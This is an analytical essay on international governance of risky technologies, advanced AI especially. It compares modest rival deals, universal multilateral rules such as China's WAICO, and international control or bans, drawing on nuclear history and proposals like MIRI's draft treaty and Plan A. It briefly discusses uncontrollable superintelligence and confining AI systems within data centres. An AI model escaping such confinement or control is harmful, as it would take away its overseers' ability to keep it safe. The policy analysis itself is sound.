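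Nuclear testing may be the best counterexample. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which their appendix of arms control treaties omits, drove American, British and Soviet tests underground. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions never came into force, yet for more than two decades afterwards none of the five recognised nuclear powers carried out a confirmed test. Governments test to develop new warheads, and nothing fully replaces a nuclear weapon. But these governments already had reliable warheads and a great deal of data from earlier tests, so they could keep their weapons while giving up possible improvements.

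The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that no great power seems to have accepted an inspected ban on inventing a weapon that it thought might be decisive and could not replace. Great powers have faced that choice only a few times, so this is weak evidence about what they would do next time. It is also a poor guide to whether rivals will accept limits on numbers, tests and deployment, as they have done repeatedly.

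This history is also a problem for the first view. If rivals mostly restrict technologies they can do without, the agreements they keep may be the ones that reduce the danger least.

### A club of two against a treaty of everyone

The earlier comparison of a modest deal with a universal treaty left out how outsiders might react. Suppose the world carries out 100 units of some dangerous activity a year, and two rival states account for 90 of them. A universal treaty, which everyone signs because it requires little, cuts all activity by 5 percent, to 95 units. A minilateral agreement, one among only the few states whose behaviour matters most, binds just the two rivals, who halve their share from 90 units to 45. Outsiders take advantage and double theirs from 10 to 20. The total is then 65, a cut of 35 percent. Outsiders would have to increase their activity fivefold, to 50 units, to erase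 the minilateral agreement's advantage over the universal treaty.

Outsiders might expand because business moves to them, as it could have done with CFCs, or because the leaders' restraint makes it possible to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a similar worry about the parties themselves: a cap could keep competitors so close together that it maximises the number on the verge of a breakthrough, each tempted to cheat or skip precautions.

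The arithmetic assumes that danger rises in proportion to total activity. This is nearly true if each unit carries an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, in which case the club lowers the overall chance from about 9.5 percent to 6.3 percent. If each unit carries a 5 percent chance, the same cut in activity lowers the overall chance only from 99.4 percent to 96.4 percent, because the remaining 65 units are still almost certain to cause at least one catastrophe.

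The club may achieve nothing against a weakest-link problem. Suppose the rivals' pathogen laboratories are safe and the danger comes from one careless laboratory in a third country. The club still cuts total activity by 35 percent, but the careless laboratory is as dangerous as before. If the outsiders' expansion includes a second such laboratory, the world is worse off. The universal treaty hardly helps either, since the careless laboratory runs only 5 percent fewer experiments and takes no more care with the rest. An agreement has to change how that laboratory behaves, and having many signatories does not guarantee this.

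Small agreements therefore work best where the dangerous activity needs equipment that only a few states or companies can afford. Building the most advanced AI systems has required such equipment. But the computing power needed to train a system of any given ability falls every year, and using one can cost as little as a few cents. As more people become able to carry out the dangerous activity, members of a small agreement have to control outsiders' actions as well as their own.

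### Whose safety counts

A government that says it only wants "what works" has usually already decided what a framework should achieve, and for whom. *The Purposes of Arms Control* connects people's aims to what they think causes war. People who blame the arms industry and the culture around it want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward whoever shoots first want limits that make the balance more stable. Those who blame aggressive states want agreements that keep those states weaker. In the naval treaties between the world wars, the United States and Britain imposed a ratio that allowed Japan six tons of major warships for every ten of theirs. A British admiral and a Japanese admiral could agree on every fact about that ratio and still disagree about whether it worked if they wanted different things from it.

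The missile treaty of 1987 nearly raised the same problem. An earlier version would have removed the missiles from Europe but let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia. West Europeans would have been safer, but Japan was within range of those warheads and objected. The final treaty abolished the missiles everywhere.

NPT+ would permanently divide states into those that may hold transformative AI and those that may not. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that a world of "haves" and "have-nots" is probably unavoidable under such a rule. Sharing the economic benefits would soften the division, but a country without the technology might still be more exposed to pressure from the countries that have it, even if it were safer from a global catastrophe.

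Supporters of the first view can reply that extinction would kill everyone, so an agreement that makes it less likely also benefits people who had no say in it. This is a good reply about extinction itself, but it leaves open who bears the burdens and how much risk is acceptable. Two rivals might tolerate a 1 percent chance of catastrophe for a technology whose profits go mostly to them. People elsewhere, who would face the same risk for little of the profit, could reasonably choose differently.

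Someone who judges by effectiveness can partly answer this by stating whose danger an agreement reduces, by how much, and whose it increases. But those estimates would probably come from the states that gained most from the agreement, and governments outside it might not believe them.

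## The second view: rules for a shared danger must be made by everyone

Advocates of multilateral governance object to two rivals deciding for everyone how much danger is acceptable. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, expressed this view at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

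Advocates of this view tend to believe both that leaving countries out is unjust and that it doesn't work, but the two claims need different support. If leaving Kenya out of a deal is unjust, it is still unjust when the deal works. An advocate whose only objection to narrow deals is that they fail should welcome one that succeeds.

### A say for everyone at risk

The moral argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, which political philosophers call the all-affected principle. Suppose a company wants to store explosives next to a village. The villagers should have a say, even if they are poor and own no explosives, because an accident would kill them. A technology that could end humanity puts everyone in the villagers' position. It could kill people in Lesotho as well as people in Washington, so a person's claim to a say does not depend on how powerful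 their government is.

The principle leaves open what counts as having a say. If every villager had a veto, one of them could block a plan to move the explosives somewhere safer. Buchanan and Keohane rejected universal consent for a similar reason. It also isn't obvious that states should speak for people. In the same speech, Guterres said that "all humanity" must shape the technology, and then asked for a seat for every nation. One seat per state gives Tuvalu's ten thousand or so people the same weight as India's 1.4 billion, and a dictator's seat may give his subjects no voice. Future generations, who have the most to lose, cannot take part.

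Supporters of a narrow deal can reply that the villagers care more about staying alive than about taking part in the talks. If two governments could remove most of the danger this year, and a conference of 190 governments would need ten years, most people at risk would presumably tell the two to go ahead. That seems right when the difference is so large, but it is a guess about what other people would accept, and the two governments could test it by asking them. They could publish their terms, hear objections and explain which ones they rejected, without giving anyone else a vote. Exposure to the risk is therefore a stronger argument for a right to be heard than for universal membership.

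### Fairness as a reason to comply

Advocates also claim that governments are more likely to obey a rule they regard as fair. One reason is that some people within a government can obstruct or expose a violation. Legislators can refuse to fund it, scientists can refuse to work on it, and an official who believes in the rule may report the violation to an inspector.

In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to keep a deal, mutual restraint was worth 3 a year, an arms race 1 a year, and cheating 5 in its first year. If this resistance lowers the first-year value of cheating to 4, keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating for a government that values each year at least a third as much as the year before. Without the resistance, the government had to value each year at least half as much. Fairness can therefore keep a less patient government in the deal.

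The same resistance is not enough if cheating wins a decisive lead. A government that cheats then gets 5 every year instead of 3, and a single loss of 1 never outweighs the gain. Fairness would also have to change what the government wants or lead someone to expose the programme before it succeeds.

Direct evidence that fairness makes states comply is hard to find, because the rules that governments call fair often suit them. For example, a fund helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. An advocate of multilateralism might call the fund fair treatment and a realist might call it a bribe, and both explanations fit what the two countries did.

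### The countries left outside

A country outside a deal may develop the technology itself, or host people whose own governments have banned their work. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. But a fairer treaty might not have stopped India, because it had also fought a war with China, which later acquired nuclear weapons.

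AI already has many potential hosts. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index of AI models, and people had downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models nearly a billion times in total. A rule that binds only companies in the United States and China would not govern what someone in a third country does with a copy.

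This example also supports the other side, because both families of models came from one of the two rivals. If Washington and Beijing agreed not to release their most capable models for download, outsiders would have less to copy. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. Excluding outsiders from rule-making is more dangerous when they can do the harm without the leading powers' help, as they may be able to with pathogens.

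### Norms and the nuclear taboo

The constructivists' best-known example of a norm that changed what governments want is the nuclear taboo, a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that the taboo developed gradually after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and helps explain why no government has used nuclear weapons in war since.

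Tannenwald compares American decisions in different wars. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea. Minutes of a National Security Council meeting that March record Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on these weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, small nuclear weapons might have been useful against Iraqi forces in the desert, but American leaders gave the idea little thought. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain this, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In her account, officials at first resented the taboo as an obstacle, but by 1991 their successors largely took it for granted. She partly credits anti-nuclear movements and non-nuclear governments that campaigned through the UN for this change.

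Scholars still dispute how much the taboo explains. American conventional weapons were far better in 1991 than in 1953, so the United States had less need for nuclear ones. Leaders may also have held back out of self-interest rather than morality, because they worried that using a nuclear weapon once would encourage others to do so later. The taboo also applies only to use, and none of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its arsenal because of it.

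A similar taboo on dangerous AI would need an equally clear line. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded over a city, but experts disagree about when an AI system becomes too dangerous to build. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, reports that in 2025 more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state urged the UN to draw such a line by setting binding limits on AI development.

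### Institutions that outlast a thaw

When two leaders who get on well make a deal, a successor can abandon it. Advocates of multilateral rules want standing institutions because their staff, budgets and regular meetings keep governments talking even when leaders would rather not. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries do not divert it to weapons. Both superpowers remained members through the Cuban missile crisis and the tensions of the early 1980s.

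However, an institution can survive and still lose its most important members. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) reports that the Trump administration began 2026 by withdrawing from several international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. A permanent office can make it easier for a country to return later, because nobody has to renegotiate the whole arrangement, but it can do little about a rival's secret programme in the meantime.

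### Who makes the case today

Guterres speaks for an organisation of nearly every state, so his support is unsurprising. Middle powers have diplomatic influence but cannot settle such matters alone, so they too have an interest in rules that everyone makes. The Netherlands and South Korea have led worldwide consultations on military AI, which produced declarations supporting human control over critical military technologies. At the Shanghai conference, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China for founding a new international organisation for AI.

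In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, writes in a personal capacity in support of a global compact on extreme AI risk. The Strategic Foresight Group proposed the compact, a light framework in which states would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. Greminger considers most international efforts so far, which include a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, disjointed and reactive.

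Greminger argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, that states cooperate when they think it is in their interest, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even rivals to negotiate. He says little about justice, and a supporter of the first view could accept all of his reasons. He wants a broad agreement, but those reasons would also support a narrow one if the United States and China could manage the danger by themselves.

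### China's proposals

China's government has made the most ambitious proposals for multilateral rules on AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023) says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It calls for wide participation, decisions by consensus and a larger voice for developing countries. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, and barriers that disrupt the supply chain, apparently a reference to American controls on chip exports. China also supported discussions within the UN framework about creating an international body to govern AI.

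The next year, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point action plan, which described the UN as the "main channel" for global AI governance, Basu reports. He also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by early August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. WAICO is open to any state. A council makes decisions and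 a secretariat carries them out. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the organization follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system.

The day after the signing, China's president set out his hopes for the organisation in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for "true multilateralism" and an important role for the UN, and warned against a new historical injustice in AI. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes over five years, but about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world will not close the gap by themselves. He also called for early-warning and emergency systems, and for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI.

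Much of this is about getting a fair share of AI, whereas the argument from exposure to risk is about having a say over its dangers. A country with a full say could vote for strict limits on everyone, including itself. If every country used an equal right to develop AI, there would be more laboratories in which something could go wrong.

### Principle or strategy?

Most Western specialists who have commented on these proposals think they serve Chinese power. Basu argues that China wants global rules to mirror its domestic system of state control. He says technology exports increase China's material power, and its diplomacy at the UN makes that system look legitimate. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) calls WAICO a mechanism for spreading Chinese technology and influence. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster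 of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 says China increasingly uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions that it leads.

China's conduct gives them some grounds for suspicion. It described the UN as the main channel, then founded an organisation outside the UN with headquarters in China's largest city. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, suggests testing China's respect for other cultures by whether it would support the language model Taiwan is building on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing doing so. Chatham House says that when Chinese officials call for "human control" of AI, they effectively mean control by Communist Party bodies.

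More favourable readings of WAICO also have some support. INSS describes a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing that points to WAICO's openness to countries with any kind of government and its emphasis on development. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, but she can see its appeal to governments that are tired of following rules made elsewhere and cannot afford the best American models. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but within three months more than thirty had joined WAICO. They evidently saw some value in membership, though they may have joined for the training and the cheap models without accepting China's ideas about the state.

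Motives are mixed in most diplomacy, and Basu himself notes that the United States shaped the early internet's rules both to reflect democratic values and to benefit its companies. A better test of China's commitment is whether it would accept a rule that restrained its own developers. WAICO's three priorities, as SESEC lists them, are building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN. None of them restricts what a member may build. Veronika Blablová, another contributor to CEIAS's collection, thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it promoted rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. So far, though, WAICO does more to spread AI than to limit its dangers. By the earlier formula, it would have almost no effect on existential risk even if every country joined and complied fully, because its terms demand so little.

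### When a great power refuses

The main objection to the second view is that great powers can ignore such rules or stop them from being adopted. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a binding resolution there. The General Assembly has no veto, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. Consensus, which China favours, lets any participant block a decision. The 2024 resolution on AI capacity may have passed by consensus partly because it required so little of the countries that lead in AI. Vice President JD Vance made clear in Paris in February 2025 that America's priority was to win the AI race. The Stimson Center's *Great Powers Have Lost the Plot* (2024) concludes from history that international systems tend to work when the major powers are invested in them.

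Advocates of multilateral rules can concede most of this and still reply that ideals set the terms on which great powers later bargain. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-armed members promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, largely because countries giving up the weapon wanted something in return. The nuclear-armed members have not disarmed, but other governments have quoted the promise at review conferences ever since, and anyone who wants tighter controls on those governments has to answer them. Treaties built on such promises have a mixed record, so the example shows only that an ideal can change what a great power has to explain to other governments.

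Xi's speech may be a more recent example. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks. She thinks they now give it more room because a country that wants to lead has to address concerns that other countries share. If so, a foreign audience with no power to compel China has changed what Xi says in public. He may also be worried about safety himself, now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

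If this reply is correct, the ideals governments adopt first matter a great deal. Suppose governments accept China's principle that every country has an equal right to develop AI. If the United States and China later agreed that some systems are too dangerous to spread, they would have to ask other countries to give up a right that China had told them they had.

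## The third view: only international control or a ban is enough

People who hold the third view want an international authority to control the technology, or a ban that covers every country. Supporters of modest deals and supporters of universal rules can both welcome an agreement that removes part of a danger. The third group thinks this is not enough when a single failure would cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it and revise the treaty.

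They argue that small risks accumulate. If the chance of a final catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of one within a century is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). An agreement that halves the yearly risk lowers this to 39 percent, but over two centuries the chance is again 63 percent. Any steady risk becomes a near certainty if it lasts long enough, so they conclude that only the most ambitious kind of agreement, one that brings the risk close to zero, would work permanently.

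Partial measures can still be useful. Cutting the total risk over a century from 63 percent to 39 percent would be an enormous achievement, and the yearly risk may not stay steady. If it began at 1 percent and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 18 percent. A partial agreement can therefore be very valuable if it buys time for a better one. The third view is more persuasive when one violation anywhere could kill everyone, because an agreement that binds most countries may then change only who causes the catastrophe.

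### An authority that would own the uranium

Governments came closest to trying international control in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied that attempt in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about later technologies. In January, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary, chaired it with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report, which was finished in March.

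The consultants assumed inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended. The consultants proposed a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. A country that owned such a plant would then be in violation, whatever it intended.

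Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing it with another form of the same element to make it useless in a bomb. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that none would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its soil if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages, and would keep making bombs until the authority existed.

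The plan had serious gaps. Denaturing does not work, and Zaidi and Dafoe think experts could plausibly have foreseen this. The consultants also left open whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or go to the UN, probably because Americans disagreed about it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Oppenheimer's team had designed the bomb, the consultants relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment.

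### Baruch, Gromyko and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts.

Baruch's version left mining and refining to private companies. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States would have revealed much in return, so Washington could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn.

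Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone had shown that the controls worked.

Each plan thus asked the other side to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. In this comparison, Baruch was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

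The negotiators argued at length about the veto, even though the veto hardly mattered. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, without asking the UN. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, so he had little room to compromise.

In December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The superpowers' combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded five years later, was much weaker, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026).

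### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough to produce it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them diplomatic leverage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviets.

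Secrecy made the Americans' own thinking worse. In January 1946, military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better information or more skilful diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two sides with roughly equal forces.

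It is hard to say how sincere the offer was. Some historians see Baruch's version as propaganda from the start, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published as Washington prepared for a second round of talks on strategic arms, describes an early and serious attempt. Both may be partly right. The consultants seem to have believed in their proposal, while Baruch wanted a deal only if the United States had to give up little. By mid-1946 the administration had lost hope, and both it and Moscow were negotiating for show.

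Supporters of the third view can still take some encouragement from this history. In less than a year, an idea that would normally have sounded utopian became the official policy of the only country with the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of a spectacular new weapon and a recent war that had discredited ordinary politics. They also found that support from realists was possible and perhaps crucial, but short-lived. This is a single case, and a few different decisions might have changed the outcome.

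### Realists who gave up on the nation-state

Some realists reached similar conclusions without expecting much from diplomacy. John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", argued in 1957 that people give their loyalty to whatever can protect them. Gunpowder had made castles useless and helped territorial states replace feudal lords. These states protected their people behind defensible borders, which Herz called a "hard shell", but bombers and nuclear missiles could fly over them. He reasoned that if a government could no longer protect its citizens from destruction, the main reason for having separate states was gone.

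Hans Morgenthau, perhaps the best-known realist of the period, wrote in 1948 that lasting peace required a world state, and that no such state could exist until people felt they belonged to a world community. By the 1960s he thought nuclear weapons had left the nation-state unable to protect its people, but he still had no convincing account of how to replace it. Herz partly retracted his prediction in 1968, after nuclear stalemate and the nationalism of newly independent countries had helped states last longer than he expected.

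The political scientist Daniel Deudney developed the argument in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that when people in different places can destroy each other quickly and completely, living without a common authority becomes intolerable, as it would be inside a city. But a single all-powerful ruler would also threaten their safety, so Deudney wants states to bind each other through shared institutions that no member controls. His model is the United States before 1861, whose member states kept militias and considerable independence. That union ended in civil war, which is a reason for caution about the model.

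Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) extends the worry to technologies not yet invented. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physicists did not know this in advance. If anyone could have made a bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven, some people would have done so, and cities might not have survived.

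Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing serious harm, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act has someone willing to do it. A technology that tempts states to strike first would require stronger global governance, and a bomb that individuals could easily make would also require close surveillance of individuals. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he describes the surveillance in deliberately Orwellian terms. His argument is conditional, so someone can accept it and still doubt that any particular technology would make such devastation likely.

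### A draft ban on superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, requires international control or a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building it with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, because nobody knows how to make such a system share human goals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a much fuller draft treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

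They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades, if necessary. They also think the halt must be global. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest, another competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Their draft limits training, the computation that produces an AI model. It counts this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

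| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site at first.

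Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small secret project would be very slow. But the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After four more years at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 18 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

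The United States and China would initially run the agreement through a two-member Executive Council, which could admit others. Countries outside the agreement could not get AI chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft would require every country to comply without giving each an equal say, so it would fail the second view's test of legitimacy, even though it is far more ambitious than anything the first view recommends.

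*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book's case for a treaty depends on two claims that the book defends much less fully than its claim about the danger: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. *Plan A* takes a different position on the first claim, and *The Closing Window* addresses the second.

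### Plan A: slow down, then go ahead

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do and is not meant as a forecast. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

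Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes the terms. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones. They would move these chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each country's auditors could monitor the other's activity. Companies would keep building AI under a shared limit on its abilities, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate.

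In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. These systems would work on how to make a superintelligence safe, and guards, other AI systems and very slow network connections would keep them inside the data centres. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth it created, but would have little real say.

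The paper assumes that each side will hide whatever it can. It estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to win a decisive lead, which is one reason its plan is to finish within a decade or two. It also expects a longer halt would probably collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear arsenals, for example, expired in 2026.

Scher and colleagues disagree with *Plan A* about the middle stage. They doubt that early human-level systems would be trustworthy or controllable enough to solve the safety problem, and think relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. *Plan A* raises the concern that a halt would not last if it had to wait for human researchers to solve that problem. Both concerns seem reasonable. The choice depends on whether the political agreement or the AI systems' confinement would fail first, and nobody has been able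 to test that.

### Acting before the option disappears

Governments may not be ready for either plan. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) asks what would stop them from restraining AI later if they changed their minds. Chips could spread to too many hidden sites. Better methods could let people train dangerous models on small clusters. Estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the fastest rate, one year would weaken limits on computation almost as much as four years at the slowest.

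Barnett thinks governments could reverse some setbacks, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, but would find it almost impossible to undo the creation of a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His term covers any system that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. A large model's files can fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

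If a developer did train such a model, Barnett thinks governments should at least monitor everything the developer runs and watch for leaks, though the model might already have leaked. He would much prefer that governments act earlier. Because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he recommends relatively cheap steps now: chips that report their location, mandatory reports on what new models can do, research into monitoring, and talks with China.

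These steps are compatible with the first view, since they keep a stricter agreement possible without committing anyone to it. The most awkward step is Barnett's proposal to use export controls to keep chip-making equipment in few hands, because China has condemned such barriers and its cooperation is essential to any halt.

### Would a great power agree?

No great power has ever given an international authority control of a technology it thought might be decisive. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared interest in avoiding disaster is different from a bargain that each side has reason to keep. He notes that the people who wrote the scenario individually gave *Plan A* only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that in their analysis they estimated about a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously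 impaired within ten years.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger. Stalin's example is discouraging, since he knew what atomic bombs could do and wanted them all the more, though he could expect to control his bombs. A leader would have no reason to want a superintelligence if he believed that nobody could control it, but he would want it badly if he thought his own engineers could. Agreement therefore depends heavily on the technical question of whether anyone can control a superintelligence, which experts still dispute.

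Conditions are better than in 1946 in one respect, because both rivals already have advanced AI. China might welcome an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level, since it is behind. The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. In 1946, too, the leader had the least reason to compromise. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, but those treaties limited weapons that both already had.

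Scher and colleagues also propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. This makes their plan more realistic, but by proposing it they concede that partial agreements are worth having.

Even someone who thinks a ban would work far better might have reason to pursue a modest deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban would remove 80 percent of the danger but has a 5 percent chance of adoption, while a modest deal would remove 10 percent and has a 60 percent chance. The expected reduction is 4 percent for the ban and 6 percent for the deal. Campaigners may not have to choose, since the deal could lead to the ban. But if the deal made governments complacent, or used up the time in which a ban was still possible, pursuing only the ban could be better.

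### The danger of a lasting tyranny

An authority strong enough to stop every state from building a weapon might also be strong enough to rule them. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, so the risk of one should be counted along with the risk of extinction. Suppose a world authority cut the yearly risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but had a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming such a tyranny. The combined risk over a century would fall from 63 percent to about 45 percent, a smaller reduction than the authority's supporters might expect. If the yearly chance of tyranny were 0.9 percent, the combined risk would be about the same as without the authority.

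Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, with little public oversight. Here they assume that somebody could control it, although the main argument for the ban depends on this being unlikely. They also compare the ban only with an unregulated race, but national laws or a narrower agreement might restrain those few people with less surveillance.

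*Plan A* would leave power divided between two governments. According to Astral Codex Ten, existing companies would keep building AI, and each government would audit the other's data centres. Later in the scenario, though, governments give trusted AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, partly to prevent coups. If the governments were wrong to trust these systems, they might be unable to take that power back.

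Deudney's answer is to divide power so that no member can dominate, much as Oppenheimer's consultants wanted to spread the atomic plants among several countries. This stops one government from seizing everything, but it lets each government seize what is on its own soil. If the authority the consultants proposed had broken down, several countries would have had the means to start making bombs.

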